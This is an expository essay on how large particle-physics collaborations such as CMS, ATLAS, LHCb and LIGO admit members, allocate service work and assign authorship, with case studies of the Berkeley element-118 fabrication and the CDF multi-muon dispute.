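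An institute that is not a full member of LHCb can take part through a host institute, which must take long-term responsibility for any hardware or software that its guest builds into the experiment. A host that vouches for careless people may therefore spend years repairing their work. Maastricht University took part through Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, before it became a full member, according to Nikhef's *Maastricht University full member of LHCb collaboration at CERN* (2026). At ATLAS, the host of an associate institute takes on the extra costs and service work that come with it.

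### Partial access for partial members

Collaborations also work with people and institutes that have not taken on all the duties of membership and that receive less in return. CMS gives institutes preparing for full membership a cooperating status, normally for up to about five years. LHCb gives individuals different access rights according to the work they do. ATLAS has short-term associates, who join one project, and a separate arrangement for the outside physicists who write its simulation programs.

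| Status | Access | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| CMS cooperating institute | Physics data and collaboration tools | Papers to which its members contributed directly |
| LHCb technical associate | Software for detector work; no LHCb data or internal physics results | On request, papers about a part of the detector |
| LHCb software associate | Software, with limited data and simulation for developing it; no internal physics results | On request, software and computing papers |
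| LHCb affiliate, such as a theorist | Full access for a year, renewable | On request, individual papers |
| ATLAS short-term associate | Unpublished results and, if the project needs them, real and simulated data | Co-authorship, an acknowledgement or a reference, depending on the work |
| ATLAS outside author of simulation programs | Selected unpublished results; no direct access to data | Normally an acknowledgement at most; exceptionally, co-authorship of a public note |

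Short-term associates are an exception to the rule that people join ATLAS through an institute. The ATLAS members who want to work with an associate write a proposal explaining what expertise the associate brings and whether the associate needs the data. The relevant convener, the physics coordinator and the spokesperson must agree, and the executive board must endorse the proposal. The collaboration board hears of it afterwards. Approval covers only the proposed work and ends with it, so another project requires a new application.

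People with partial access still owe confidentiality. Under the 2015 constitution, members of a CMS cooperating institute follow the same rules on internal information and the use of data as full members. LIGO members must keep unpublished results, plans and designs to themselves, and may not pass on an idea they heard from a colleague without that colleague's permission. Even after leaving, they may not use proprietary information they obtained as members. These rules protect those who share work as well as those who use it, which was Frost-Arnold's concern.

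Outsiders who write simulation programs probably have the weakest obligation. The ATLAS physics coordinator, or a delegate, asks them by e-mail to keep the discussions confidential. ATLAS has no team leader to call if one of them breaks that confidence, so it must depend on their good faith and their wish to be invited again. It limits the risk by showing them unpublished data only after the coordinator has cleared it as reliable and not sensitive.

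Such restrictions prevent leaks better than they prevent errors. An LHCb software associate cannot see internal physics results, but a fault in the associate's algorithm could affect many of them. Colleagues who use the algorithm need evidence that it works, which limiting the associate's access does not provide.

### How far the institute's word goes

Collaborations screen institutes much more closely than the people in them. A board may spend months on a group's finances, staff and plans, but its members will probably not know the student who writes the group's calibration code ten years later. LHCb requires a leader to report when an institute grows significantly, but the report is about resources and service work. ATLAS lets several small institutes join as a cluster with one vote, and another institute can enter an existing cluster without a board vote if the spokesperson and the board's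 chair approve.

Some requirements also have little to do with the quality of a group's work. A careful group without a funding agency's support may be unable to join. ATLAS clusters help a little, since they are meant for countries where large groups are hard to form. CMS lets an institute with a single faculty member postpone the entry fee if that person has been active in CMS for three years.

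National politics matter too. An application to ATLAS needs a statement of support from the applicant's national contact physicist, who should make sure that the country's other ATLAS groups and its funding agency agree. SPRACE's *Other CERN non-Member States (OSB)*, a page by a Brazilian group in CMS, quotes a rule that CMS asks a regional representative for the views of institutes that have ties to the applicant or share its funding agency. These institutes may well know the applicant best, but they may also be competing with it for the same money. A country's standing can also change. In December 2024, LHCb removed Russia from the regions that have a seat on the committees that prepare its elections.

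A team leader may also know little about a member's daily work. On average, a leader answers for about 20 people at CMS and over 30 at ATLAS, and some of them may be based at CERN while the leader teaches at a university a thousand kilometres away. The conveners of a working group often see more of a student's analysis than the student's own institute does. The leader can still say whether the student was careful in the past, but may not have checked the present work, just as a person who answers for an AI system's code may not have read it.

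The leader's stake can also make the leader less open. A leader who discovers that a student faked a cross-check may want to correct it quietly, because a report would embarrass the institute and might end the student's career. If the leader fails to act, CMS can take the case to its board, but only if the spokesperson has heard about it. A member who finds signs of misconduct in another group's work should therefore tell someone outside that group as well as its leader.

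## Service work as the price of authorship

Newcomers to a large experiment must usually spend some months as members before they can sign its papers, and in most collaborations they or their institute must also do service work. A name on the author list should therefore show that somebody put time into the shared apparatus. Colleagues may be able to infer more from it, depending on the rules, which differ a good deal between experiments.

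### From newcomer to author

According to CMS's *Authorship*, a doctoral student or scientist needs at least a year in the collaboration and six months of service credit (four if they registered after 1 July 2025) to become an author. For physicists and engineers, the operating fee must also be up to date. Members who meet these conditions become authors automatically, but the team leader gets an e-mail and can block the change or later withdraw the right to sign. The leader can also suspend the process when someone registers. The institute then owes no extra service for that person, but the one-year wait begins only when the leader lifts the suspension.

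Under its constitution, LHCb expects its members to take part in general service tasks and obliges their institutes to do so, but it doesn't fix a number of hours. New members normally join the author list after six months and stay on it for twelve months after they leave, so someone who spends two years in LHCb can sign papers for about two and a half years. Retired members with emeritus status can sign without doing service if the spokesperson or one of the experiment's coordinators confirms each year that they are still active.

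Newcomers to ATLAS need to start the process for a technical project, called a qualification task, to see information about physics analyses and to become authors. An undated ATLAS registration form makes the team leader responsible for choosing the task and contacting a technical supervisor to get it approved. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* includes writing software to validate jets (sprays of particles), processing signals from a calorimeter and turning layouts of a planned tracking detector into engineering files. The leader of the relevant detector project has to approve the details. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* reported in 2025 that ATLAS had changed its qualification policy, so these steps may be out of date.

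The LIGO Scientific Collaboration helps decide who can sign its papers by measuring how much time each member gives to the experiment. Groups report a contribution figure for each member, which is the member's weekly research hours multiplied by the share spent on LIGO and divided by 35. People who belong to several groups add up their figures. The total must be at least 0.2, or seven hours a week. A member with 30 research hours who spends 60% of them on LIGO scores 30 × 0.6 / 35 = 0.51 and qualifies. Someone who spends half of 12 research hours on LIGO scores 0.17, which is too low.

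Authors must also have devoted at least half of their research effort to LIGO. This condition can exclude people who spend more time on LIGO than some it admits. A researcher who spends 14 hours of a 35-hour research week on LIGO (40%) fails, while a lecturer who spends seven of 14 weekly research hours on it (50%) passes. Members who fall short can petition to sign a particular paper, and the spokesperson can exempt people from the 0.2 threshold for reasons such as parental leave.

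LIGO revises its author list every February and August. To be on the February list, a member must have joined before 15 June of the previous year, so the wait is at least about eight months. Someone who joins a day too late waits about fourteen months. New members don't have to do service work during this time, because LIGO places that duty on their group, which must put a minimum share of its total contribution into operations and infrastructure.

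Rules of this kind are easy to automate. The membership database of LST, a collaboration that runs a gamma-ray telescope in the Canary Islands, computes each member's authorship period from their assigned duties, payments to a common fund and length of membership. By contrast, a working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics proposed that authors should have made a significant contribution to the "concept, design, execution and interpretation" of the research (IUPAP, 2008). If authors must contribute to all four, very few of the 2,000 people who sign a CMS paper would qualify. With a threshold in months, a collaboration at least doesn't have to argue about what counts as significant.

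### Dividing the yearly work

Members still owe service after they qualify as authors. About two years before the LHC started, ATLAS institutes began to press for a clear definition of the work needed to run the detector and a fair way to share it. ATLAS e-News' *Operation tasks in ATLAS* (2008) describes the scheme the collaboration board approved in February 2007. An operation task is work to run or maintain the detector or to process its data, but not physics analysis. Each institute's share depends on how many authors it has, including people who are still qualifying, and a student counts as 0.75. An institute with ten authors who hold doctorates and eight students therefore counts as 10 + 8 × 0.75 = 16 units. According to ATLAS's *Join as an Institution*, the collaboration still uses the student weight and also asks new groups to take on a larger share for their first two years.

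ATLAS built a web tool called the Operation Task Planner, which records the hours each member spends on operation tasks and lets members book shifts. In July 2008 it listed the equivalent of more than 600 full-time jobs, fewer than half of them filled.

The load on each author can be heavy. The ATLAS MPP Group's *ATLAS Operation Tasks* (2016) sets out the duties of the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich, which had 32 authors. The institute owed 456 shifts, or about 14 per author, plus expert work equal to a quarter of a full-time post per author. The group reckoned this expert work as about 90 more shifts per author. The total is over a hundred eight-hour days per author a year, or two fifths of a 250-day working year. In 2015 the institute delivered 80% of the expert work it owed.

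ATLAS does not let institutes replace control-room shifts with easier work. According to *Category 1* (ATLAS e-News, 2009), these shifts made up only about 13% of operation activities, but a gap in coverage could damage hardware or lose data.

ALICE, the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, has a similar rule. An institute can make up for missing service with extra shifts, but not the other way round. ALICE (2026) also gives the formula for each member's share of the service work other than shifts. Let T be the work needed in a year, in full-time posts, P the part that the common operating budget pays for, and M the number of members who count towards their institutes' operating fees. There are also N posts, mostly managerial, that T leaves out. ALICE credits each of them with exactly one average share, κ, even if the job takes up all of the holder's time, on the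 grounds that such roles are rewarding in themselves. The members' shares must then cover the ordinary work plus the credit for these posts:

Mκ = (T − P) + Nκ, so κ = (T − P) / (M − N).

For example, if T = 110, P = 10, M = 520 and N = 20, each member owes 100/500 = 0.2 of a full-time post, or 50 working days. Shifts come on top of this. ALICE counts each shift credit as 2.2 days of work, because people who take shifts also have to travel, train beside an experienced colleague and work nights and holidays. A member who owed 10 credits would add 22 days, for a total of 72. Doctoral students owe six months of service before they graduate, and can spend at most three of those months on shifts.

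Service work could help members rely on one another in four ways. It shares a burden, teaches people about the detector, lets colleagues see how a newcomer works, and may show who is committed. The evidence for these effects varies widely in quality.

### Fair shares

Sharing the burden is the best documented of the four purposes, since the institutes asked for it and the formulas exist to achieve it. Analysts need enough people to run the trigger and monitor the data, and people are more willing to give up their weekends if they think others are doing the same. Without such rules, some members would probably sign papers and leave this work to others. *A Thousand Invisible Cords Binding Astronomy and High-Energy Physics* (2007) concedes that some people on widely cited papers have contributed little, and that such abuse is perhaps easier in very large collaborations.

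The rules seem to work better between institutes than within them. ATLAS Liverpool's *LiverpoolAtlasShifts* (2011), a university group's tally of its own shifts, shows that by early June the group had taken or booked 402 of the 411 shifts it owed outside the control room that year. The colleague who organised the shifts had 128 of them, and four people had no shifts of any kind. ATLAS counts a student as three quarters of an author, but Liverpool asked its second- and third-year students for 40 shifts each and its staff for only 27. An institute can therefore meet its quota while its students do more than their share.

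This is good evidence that service rules get work done. But knowing that the makers did their share of service work helps a member very little in judging whether a particular calibration is sound.

### Learning the detector

Service can also make members better judges of each other's work. Someone who has spent three months on calibration knows roughly what can go wrong and what to ask, so their dependence on the calibrators becomes less opaque and more translucent, in Wagenknecht's terms.

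The people who ran ATLAS shifts thought that people learned from them. Steinar Stapnes, who oversaw the planning of operation tasks, told ATLAS e-News that particle physics traditionally puts graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in the control room. Christophe Clement, the run coordinator, said that people tend to relearn things on their first day and can then recognise a problem and fix it. ATLAS therefore grouped shifts into blocks of a few days. It also required anyone taking a night shift to have recent day or evening experience, partly to avoid waking the experts repeatedly.

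How much people learn must depend on the task. A Liverpool physicist needed five days of training at CERN to operate one of the tracking detectors, including three days of shadowing. Monitoring data quality in the control room required only written instructions and one shadow shift. The Munich group told its members that the most comfortable way to meet their duty was to find an expert task close to their current work. This probably produces better work than sending a specialist to do something unfamiliar, but a specialist who does this learns less about the parts of the detector that other people look after.

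The argument that analysts learn from service work is plausible, but it comes from the organisers' experience. A proper test would compare the mistakes of analysts who had worked on the detector with those of analysts who had not.

### Being seen at work

Colleagues also see what a newcomer can do over months of work on a technical project. The supervisor learns whether the newcomer tests code before handing it over and admits mistakes. ATLAS also scheduled the same shifters together several times in a week so they would get to know one another. Working together gives colleagues the direct evidence of competence that Machery asks for, which an institute's reputation cannot provide.

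Other members can then use what the supervisor has seen. ATLAS (2020) told a European working group on the recognition of individuals that it had added more information about people's contributions to an internal database that all members can consult. The database also records the roles people have held. An analyst can look up who worked on a calibration and ask someone who worked with them. This is presumably the basis for the claim in *A Thousand Invisible Cords* that members of a collaboration can judge individual contributions. IUPAP's working group wanted to give outsiders similar information through a public web page for each paper, naming those who had done essential work on operation, calibration or computing.

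However, a reader can learn very little of this from the author list. Qualifying is evidence of care only if careless people fail to qualify more often than careful ones, and the CMS conditions do not include a judgement of how well anyone worked. Unless the team leader steps in, a careless member becomes an author after the same number of months as a careful one. A supervisor's opinion is much better evidence, but the analyst has to ask for it.

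### Service as a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that doing something difficult can signal a hidden quality if people who lack that quality find the signal too difficult to imitate. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if education is harder for less able people, a degree can indicate ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

Service might indicate commitment. Suppose that being an author is worth one month of extra work per year to a member, and that qualifying takes four months of service. A member who expects to sign papers for five years will do the service, but one who expects to sign for two will not. Colleagues can then conclude that authors mostly plan to stay, and people who plan to stay are the most likely to benefit from honesty in a repeated game. Requiring more service is not always better, because at six months the member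 with the five-year plan would decline too.

It is much harder to see how service could indicate care. A careless person who half-watches the screens and answers e-mail during an eight-hour shift gets the same credit as a careful one who concentrates throughout, and for less effort. In Spence's model, a signal has to be easier to send for people who have the quality it indicates, but here it is easier for those who lack it. Unless somebody checks the work, hours of service are therefore no sign of care.

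Service work is also an imperfect signal of commitment. It reveals something about the people who do it only if they could have refused, but at ATLAS the team leader picks the qualification task, and ALICE requires service from every doctoral student. A student who does what the supervisor and the rules require reveals little about their own plans. The institute, however, has shown commitment by giving up some of the student's time.

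Service also brings rewards, which offset some of the effort and so make it less informative about the people who do it. In 2016 the ATLAS MPP Group told its members that service credit counted when ATLAS chose conference speakers. The credit covered service in the current year and the three before it. The first full-time year's worth earned 5 points and each further year's worth earned 1.5, up to a maximum of 9.5. Someone who cared only about giving talks would have had good reason to do a year of service and much less reason to do a second.

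On the other hand, service brings less prestige than analysis. In its 2020 reply to the same working group, CMS worried that people did not value technical work as highly as analysis, and wrote, "The mere fact that we call such work 'service work' says it all." It had also merged a separate award for detector work into a general one, because members saw the separate award as second-tier. If service is poorly rewarded, people who do far more than they owe may be showing commitment after all. But the author list does not distinguish them from people who did the minimum, and the idea that service works as a signal so far rests more on theory than on evidence.

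### What the hours leave out

Collaborations count hours of service work because hours are easy to count. In 2011 the Liverpool group noted that shifts checking the quality of electron and photon data were hard to get because many people wanted them, and that they typically involved little work or training. A physicist on a remote computing shift might be busy for half of the eight hours. ATLAS gave night and weekend shifts in the control room about twice the credit of weekday ones, but this compensates people for the inconvenience and doesn't measure how well they did the job. In its 2020 reply ATLAS acknowledged that technical contributions are harder to measure than physics analyses.

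The numbers are also a better measure of institutes' work than of individuals' work. At CMS, each person must work a set number of months to become an author, but an institute can pool the yearly duty of those who have qualified. SPRACE's *Services and Shifts*, the ledger of a Brazilian group in CMS, notes that the required quarter of a full-time post per author was an average across all members. By 2018 CMS had raised the requirement to four months per author, so the group's eight authors owed at least 32 months. The ledger lists 33.2 months of completed work, including 12.7 months for running a computing centre. Those 12.7 months are recorded as 2.54 months for each of five people, as if the group had divided the total equally among them.

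In 2012 the credit for such centres depended on how much disk space they pledged. CMS had 492 months to distribute, and the group had pledged 720 of 27,837 terabytes:

492 × 720 / 27,837 = 12.7 months.

CMS has good reason to reward the useful work of running a computing centre. But a colleague would be misled by reading the reward as a record of what individuals did, or how carefully they did it.

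The Munich institute pooled its duties too. One of its subgroups was responsible for the share of 11 authors, some of whom were no longer active, and spread the shifts over about 15 people, including some who had not yet qualified. One person who was not among the institute's authors earned more than half of the subgroup's shift credits for 2016. ATLAS also lets a cluster of small institutes meet its obligations as a whole.

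Pooling service work makes sense because people who live near CERN can take the control-room shifts while colleagues on another continent maintain software, and nobody has to fly across the Atlantic to meet a quota. But it weakens the evidence about any one person, because an institute that has met its full quota may have authors who did no service work that year.

Members also argue about what counts as service work. In 2008 ATLAS e-News complained that many people were spending too much time worrying about special cases and borderline tasks. ALICE has tried to settle such questions in advance. A guide earns two hours of service credit for taking visitors round the experiment. A student earns 15 minutes for running an analysis train, a batch job that processes data for several analyses at once. Each physics working group runs up to 3,500 trains a year, which earns as much as 875 hours. Work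 on upgrading the detector earns nothing until ALICE has approved a full technical design, and after that it earns only a fraction of the hours worked, set each year by a board.

These decisions are reasonable if the aim is to share out all the work the experiment needs, including tours. They also mean that two authors with the same credit may have done very different things. One may have corrected the response of a calorimeter while the other showed school groups around. An analyst deciding whether to rely on one of them should ask what the service was and who supervised it, since the total number of hours will not help.

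## What a name on the author list commits a member to

Members who have qualified as authors sign all of their experiment's physics papers by default. Whether a colleague should take two thousand names to mean that many people checked the result depends on what members do between the end of the analysis and publication.

### From finished analysis to signed paper

At CMS, an analysis that is nearly ready goes to a pre-approval meeting. The analysts must share the work with all members at least a week beforehand, and one analyst presents it. Discussions can get heated, which the CMS Collaboration attributed to signatories wanting their papers to be watertight. The working group oversees the analysis up to this point, and then the review committee takes over. The physics coordinator and the chair of the publications committee pick the reviewers for their relevant skills.

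The analysts answer the reviewers' questions and make changes until the result is ready for an approval talk. CMS announces the talk and freezes the documentation two weeks ahead, so that everyone who wants to object can read the same version. Ideally, another physicist could reproduce the analysis from the write-up. After the talk, the reviewers either approve the analysis or ask for more work.

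The text of the paper goes through a separate review. The signatories who can comment on the draft include some former members, because members keep signing papers for a year after they leave CMS. The analysts and reviewers then do a final reading of the entire paper, and the publications committee sends it to a journal. Under the CMS constitution of 2015, this committee also settles conflicts between analysts and reviewers.

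The rule at LHCb sounds stricter because it requires the collaboration to have "reviewed, understood and approved" a result before anyone discloses it. An editorial board makes sure the analysts have dealt with all comments. If people still disagree, the board's chair, the physics coordinator and the spokesperson decide together.

A member's objection can therefore fail, and the member can then only take their name off the paper. An LHCb author does this by telling the board's chair before the author list is final, and CMS authors have the same right. In extraordinary cases, the CMS spokesperson and the chair of the collaboration board may also tell a journal that CMS does not endorse a paper the journal has received.

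### What a signature asserts

The CMS Collaboration speaks of a "right and duty" to contribute to each paper, but a member who does nothing is still listed as an author. A name on the list therefore means that the person qualified as an author, that the collaboration approved the result by its usual procedure, and that the person had a chance to withdraw and didn't. The person may not have worked on the analysis or read the draft, and may not be able to explain the result.

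A member could hardly read every paper that carries their name. According to IUPAP's *Report by the Working Group on Authorship in Large Scientific Collaborations* (2005), the experiments BaBar and Belle were each publishing about a hundred journal and conference papers a year. A conscientious author would have had to read and understand one every two and a half working days. The working group, whose members came from the large collaborations, thought that very few authors, if any, did this.

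Silence is also weak evidence of agreement. Withdrawing one's name was "rare and not encouraged", because collaborations preferred that the analysts answer criticism until everybody was satisfied. A member who says nothing may be convinced, but may equally be busy or assume that somebody better informed has read the draft.

### Responsibility shared among thousands

Critics say that if everyone signs a paper, nobody in particular answers for the result. The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg develop this criticism in *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* (2017). They expect an author to be accountable, meaning able to explain and defend the work. But in very large projects, people with different training make many small judgments, such as which data to discard or how cautious to be about an uncertainty. These judgments depend partly on which mistakes each person most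 wants to avoid. Nobody knows all the judgments, so there may be no one who can answer for the whole work.

The Higgs mass measurement could have this problem. Suppose some of the people who estimated the 67 components of the photon energy uncertainty preferred to err on the large side, while others gave their best guess. The analyst who combined the components could defend the arithmetic but could not say how cautious the total was. In an earlier paper, *Accountability and values in radically collaborative research* (2014), the same three philosophers proposed that such projects need a model of their own social organisation that covers the participants' interests and how these affect the methods.

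This is a good argument against expecting any one signatory to defend the whole paper, but a less convincing one that nobody is accountable, because a collaboration can divide that job among its members. Someone who doubts the photon energies can ask the spokesperson, who can find the calibrators. Responsibility for how the parts fit together is easier to lose track of, and it falls mainly on the reviewers.

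In *The Collective Author* (2003), the historian Peter Galison describes how particle physicists use committees and authorship rules to let hundreds of people publish as if they were a single author, although no one person has all the knowledge behind the paper. Mario Biagioli, in *Rights or Rewards?* (2003), compares their practice with that of medicine, where journal editors want each author to take responsibility for the paper's contents. At CDF, an experiment at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, members earned a place on a standard author list by working on the experiment rather than on the particular paper, so a name on such a list is mainly a record of labour.

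Many physicists defend listing all active members as authors. The people who analyse the data also design, build and run the detector, and IUPAP's working group gave this as the overriding reason for the practice. Equal credit also spares collaborations from deciding who among several hundred people deserves it most. De Almeida Dias and Vincter (2020), in *Some feedback from ATLAS*, call alphabetical lists a great strength. They oppose publishing internal analysis notes, or statistics based on them, partly because singling out the analysts could create a two-tier collaboration and drive away experts in hardware and software.

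These are good reasons to give everyone credit, but they don't show that everyone can answer for the result. The working group acknowledged that an alphabetical list also makes it harder to find the people who can. In a 2006 survey of 235 BaBar members, reported in Symmetry's *Credit where credit due*, 58% wanted to change the alphabetical list in some way. The share was highest among graduate students, at 73%, but the figures suggest that a slim majority of the others wanted a change too.

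A simple model from game theory suggests that extra signatories could even weaken checking. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described it in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that N people are about to sign a paper. Checking it costs a person c, and everyone gains b, which is larger than c, if at least one of them checks. Each would rather leave the job to somebody else. Let q be the probability that a given person skips the check. For people to be willing to do either, checking, which is worth b − c, must be worth the same as skipping, which brings b only if one of the other N − 1 people checks:

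b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b.

The probability that nobody checks is then

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If c is a tenth of b, the chance that nobody checks is 1% for two signatories, 8.5% for 15 and 10% for 2,000. A sole author would always check, because b is larger than c.

The model leaves out people's pride in their work and assumes that a single check catches any fault. It also assumes that checking is equally hard for everyone, though someone who didn't work on the analysis might need months. Still, it helps to explain why collaborations appoint reviewers. If three people know that nobody else will check, the probability that none of them checks falls to about 3%. If each of the three has a different part to examine, none can leave their part to the others.

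### The claim of element 118 at Berkeley

In August 1999 a paper with 15 authors reported the creation of an element with 118 protons, four more than the heaviest then known. The group, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California, had fired krypton ions at a lead target. A nucleus of the new element would survive for only a fraction of a millisecond, so the evidence was indirect. It consisted of three chains of alpha particles (helium nuclei), which a nucleus and its successors would have emitted one after another at the same spot in the detector.

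Victor Ninov, the first author, was the only member analysing the data that year. According to the committee that LBNL later appointed to investigate, nobody else in the group could then run the analysis program, which was also used at GSI, the German laboratory where he had worked before. But the group did not lock away the tapes of raw data, and checking them for the claimed chains took no special expertise. The committee called it "incredible" that none of the other 14 authors checked before the paper came out.

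Other laboratories raised the first doubts. GSI and the Japanese institute RIKEN repeated the experiment with about three times as many krypton ions between them. At the Berkeley group's published rate, they should have seen about nine chains, but they saw none. Berkeley's own attempt in 2000 also failed. In spring 2001 Ninov announced a new chain, but by then several colleagues could search the data with their own programs. Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002) reports that they could not find it. A working group under Darleane Hoffman, one of the 15 authors, then searched the 1999 data and found none of the original chains either.

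Investigators used old computer files to work out how somebody had made up the evidence. In 2001, a person had inserted altered output into the analysis program's log. According to the log, the program had read a 200-megabyte file in five seconds, faster than the computer could. For one of the 1999 chains, the clock readings for the same events changed across successive versions of a text file until the events looked like a decay. Another log showed that a search finished by 15 April 1999 had not found two chains that Ninov said were in those data. The group included one of them in the paper it submitted on 25 May.

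The decay times were also suspicious. Radioactive decay is random, so the times should scatter widely. Kenneth Gregorich, the group's leader, simulated a million sets of decays, and fewer than 1% had times as closely bunched as those from 1999.

The committee concluded that Ninov had fabricated the data. He had announced the chains, and the committee thought he would almost surely have noticed if anyone else had invented them. Ninov denied it. In a February 2002 statement, he stood by the integrity of his research and wrote that colleagues generally knew his password, so many people could have altered his files. He had also suggested that somebody had removed genuine events from the tapes. The committee agreed that others could have opened his files, but found no evidence that anyone else was responsible or that the tapes had changed. LBNL dismissed him in spring 2002.

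Ninov also wrote that he had expected two senior co-authors, Gregorich and Walter Loveland, to review the data themselves, and that they apparently had not. Albert Ghiorso, another co-author, told Physics Today that with a complicated apparatus "you tend to trust the group's best guy to do it right". If both accounts are honest, each side relied on the other to be careful, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. At GSI, physicists reanalysed 34 earlier decay chains and found two that were not in the raw data, both from experiments Ninov had taken part in. "To mistrust a close collaborator and good friend of many years was unthinkable," said Sigurd Hofmann, who led the reanalysis.

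The 14 other authors had already tried to retract the paper in 2001, before LBNL appointed the committee. The journal, *Physical Review Letters*, declined at first because Ninov would not sign the retraction, and printed it only in July 2002, as an editorial note. Co-authors who had been able to sign the paper without checking its false result could not easily withdraw their names without Ninov's consent.

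The American Physical Society adopted new guidelines on the duties of co-authors in November 2002, after the Berkeley report became public and soon after Bell Laboratories found that Jan Hendrik Schön had fabricated results in papers with many co-authors. As quoted by IUPAP's working group, the guidelines limit authorship to people who have made significant contributions. All authors share responsibility, but some answer for the entire paper as an accurate and verifiable report, while others make only limited contributions. Every collaboration should also have a process, understood by all members, for reviewing and questioning results and sharing the data.

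The last requirement best addresses the failure at Berkeley. Stricter limits on authorship might have removed a few names, but several co-authors had made real contributions to the experiment. The group lacked a rule that somebody other than the analyst must look at the raw data.

### The multi-muon paper at CDF

CDF had an elaborate review process. Internal referees, known as godparents, examined each paper, and the collaboration had to "bless" it before release. In 2008 members spent months reviewing one result this way and still disagreed about it.

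*Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions at √s=1.96 TeV* (Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) described collisions at the Tevatron, Fermilab's proton-antiproton collider, that produced unexpectedly many muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. Some of the muons seemed to originate outside the beam pipe, over 1.5 centimetres from the beam. About 400 members of the CDF collaboration signed the paper. Almost a third of the collaboration's 600 or so members, including entire university groups, left their names off, according to Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008).

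Those who declined to sign had not necessarily decided the result was wrong. Mark Lancaster of University College London called the effect very interesting and statistically significant, but considered the analysis a work in progress. Peter Renton said the Oxford group wanted to finish separate studies of ordinary explanations before drawing conclusions. Paolo Giromini, who led the analysis, replied that his team had done every sanity check they could think of, and that the result had scared people.

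Much of the dispute was about a single efficiency. The figures are in *Comments and Reply on: "Study of multi-muon events"* (Bethke, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2010), an exchange between a journal's editors and CDF. The sample held 743,006 events with at least two muons. In 143,743 of them, the muons met strict requirements on their tracks in the innermost detector. From well-understood particles, the analysts estimated that 24.4% of ordinary events would meet those requirements. The sample should therefore have contained

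143,743 / 0.244 = 589,111

ordinary events, which left 743,006 − 589,111 = 153,895 unexplained "ghosts". If the true efficiency were 19.3%, there would be no ghosts at all.

The journal's referees doubted that 24.4% applied to every ordinary source, such as pions and kaons that turn into muons in flight. CDF conceded that such decays might explain the number of ghosts but maintained that they could not explain the ghosts' other properties, including four times as many muons as in ordinary events. The editors shared many of the referees' doubts but published a short version of the paper in 2010, along with the objections and CDF's reply.

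Internal review removed some of the original wording about possible interpretations from the paper the 400 signed, and the published version did not claim a discovery. Just after its release, Giromini and six others posted a separate paper proposing three new particles. Readers could see from the two author lists that most of CDF was willing to sign the measurement, but only seven people had signed the speculation about new particles.

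The missing names were useful information because outsiders had trouble judging the analysis themselves. In *Ghost World*, Sekula recalls a BaBar physicist saying that reading it was like reading one of that experiment's long internal documents. According to Science 2.0's *Multimuons CDF mystery continues*, even eminent theorists who had read the paper repeatedly got the implied production rates wrong by a factor of three. Readers who noticed the short author list could tell that many people with access to the detector and the data were not ready to sign. The list did not show which step the doubters distrusted, or whether they thought the effect was false or the analysis merely unfinished. Readers needed the interviews, and later the journal's comments, to learn that.

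Nobody confirmed the signal, in independent analyses or at DZERO, the Tevatron's other large experiment. A blogger who followed the affair closely recalls in Science 2.0's *The Multimuon Analysis* that physicists eventually attributed it to CDF's inability to fully understand its muon signals. The members who didn't sign were right to be cautious, but those who signed also had a reasonable case, since the same unexplained background had affected several earlier CDF measurements and other physicists needed to know about it.

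### When a signature adds a check

Belle, an experiment in Japan with nearly 300 scientists, tried to make signatures more informative by changing the default. During the last review of a paper, each eligible member used a web page to state that they had read the paper and agreed with it, had read it and disagreed, or had not contributed enough. Only members who chose the first statement were listed as authors. Within four years the typical list had shrunk to about half of those eligible. Of 271 eligible members, 125 had signed more than three quarters of the latest 30 papers, and 44 had signed less than a quarter.

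IUPAP's working group thought Belle's authors knew more about their papers as a result. It found no evidence that funding agencies or home institutions had cut support for people with fewer publications. But the scheme relies on members' honesty, since a member can tick the first box without reading the paper.

Changing the default also changes what a missing name means. At CDF nearly everyone normally signed, so the absence of 200 names was a warning. At Belle half the names were missing from a typical paper, and a reader could not tell which members disagreed with it and which had not worked on it. Belle had collected this information on its web page, and publishing the number of members who had read the paper and disagreed would have given readers the benefit of both systems.

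The working group doubted that sign-up alone would help ATLAS or CMS much. It estimated that readers could recognise individual contributions only if no more than 10% to 15% of members signed, which for 2,000 authors would still mean 200 to 300 names. It also considered dividing a large collaboration into 10 to 15 physics groups, each with its own sign-up. That might make the lists at least ten times shorter, but some feared that members would then neglect the detector and the common software.

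A shorter author list would not have stopped the fraud at Berkeley, where 15 people signed. Reading what they received would not have been enough either, because the printout Ninov e-mailed to Loveland, which seemed to contain one of the chains, came from the doctored file. Suppose three reviewers independently check the raw data, and each has an even chance of spotting a fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If they all read the same doctored printout instead, they will probably all miss it, and so will any additional signatories who read it.

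A member's signature adds a check if the member has examined evidence that the analyst did not select and is free to refuse to sign. Few members can do this for more than a handful of papers a year. For other papers, they can at least ask whether a named reviewer has gone back to the data, and refuse to sign if nobody has. A member who signs without knowing whether anyone has done so shares in the credit but gives colleagues no further reason to rely on the result.

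## Reputation inside and outside the collaboration

Two postdoctoral researchers who are CMS authors for the same three years leave with almost the same list of publications, even if one led several analyses and the other did the minimum. A university hiring one of them learns very little from the list and has to find out some other way who did what. The people who know are mostly inside the collaboration.

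A small experiment can use its author list to recognize individual members. AWAKE, an accelerator project at CERN, puts one or two lead analysts first on its physics papers to help early-career physicists get noticed, then lists everyone else alphabetically. Members of the largest experiments have to build their reputations in other ways.

### How members make a name

For *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) observed particle physicists and molecular biologists at work and compared the two groups. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she likens a large experiment to an insect colony and writes of "the erasure of the individual epistemic subject", because members present results as spokespeople for the whole experiment. But she explains that, unlike a honey-bee, which cannot survive alone, a physicist can leave and may earn more elsewhere. Collaborations therefore look after their members'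 careers by finding them thesis topics, giving them public exposure and helping them to get jobs.

She also observed that physicists' reputations are closely tied to the equipment they work with. For example, colleagues may know someone as the person to ask about the calorimeter, but an outsider would not learn this from any paper.

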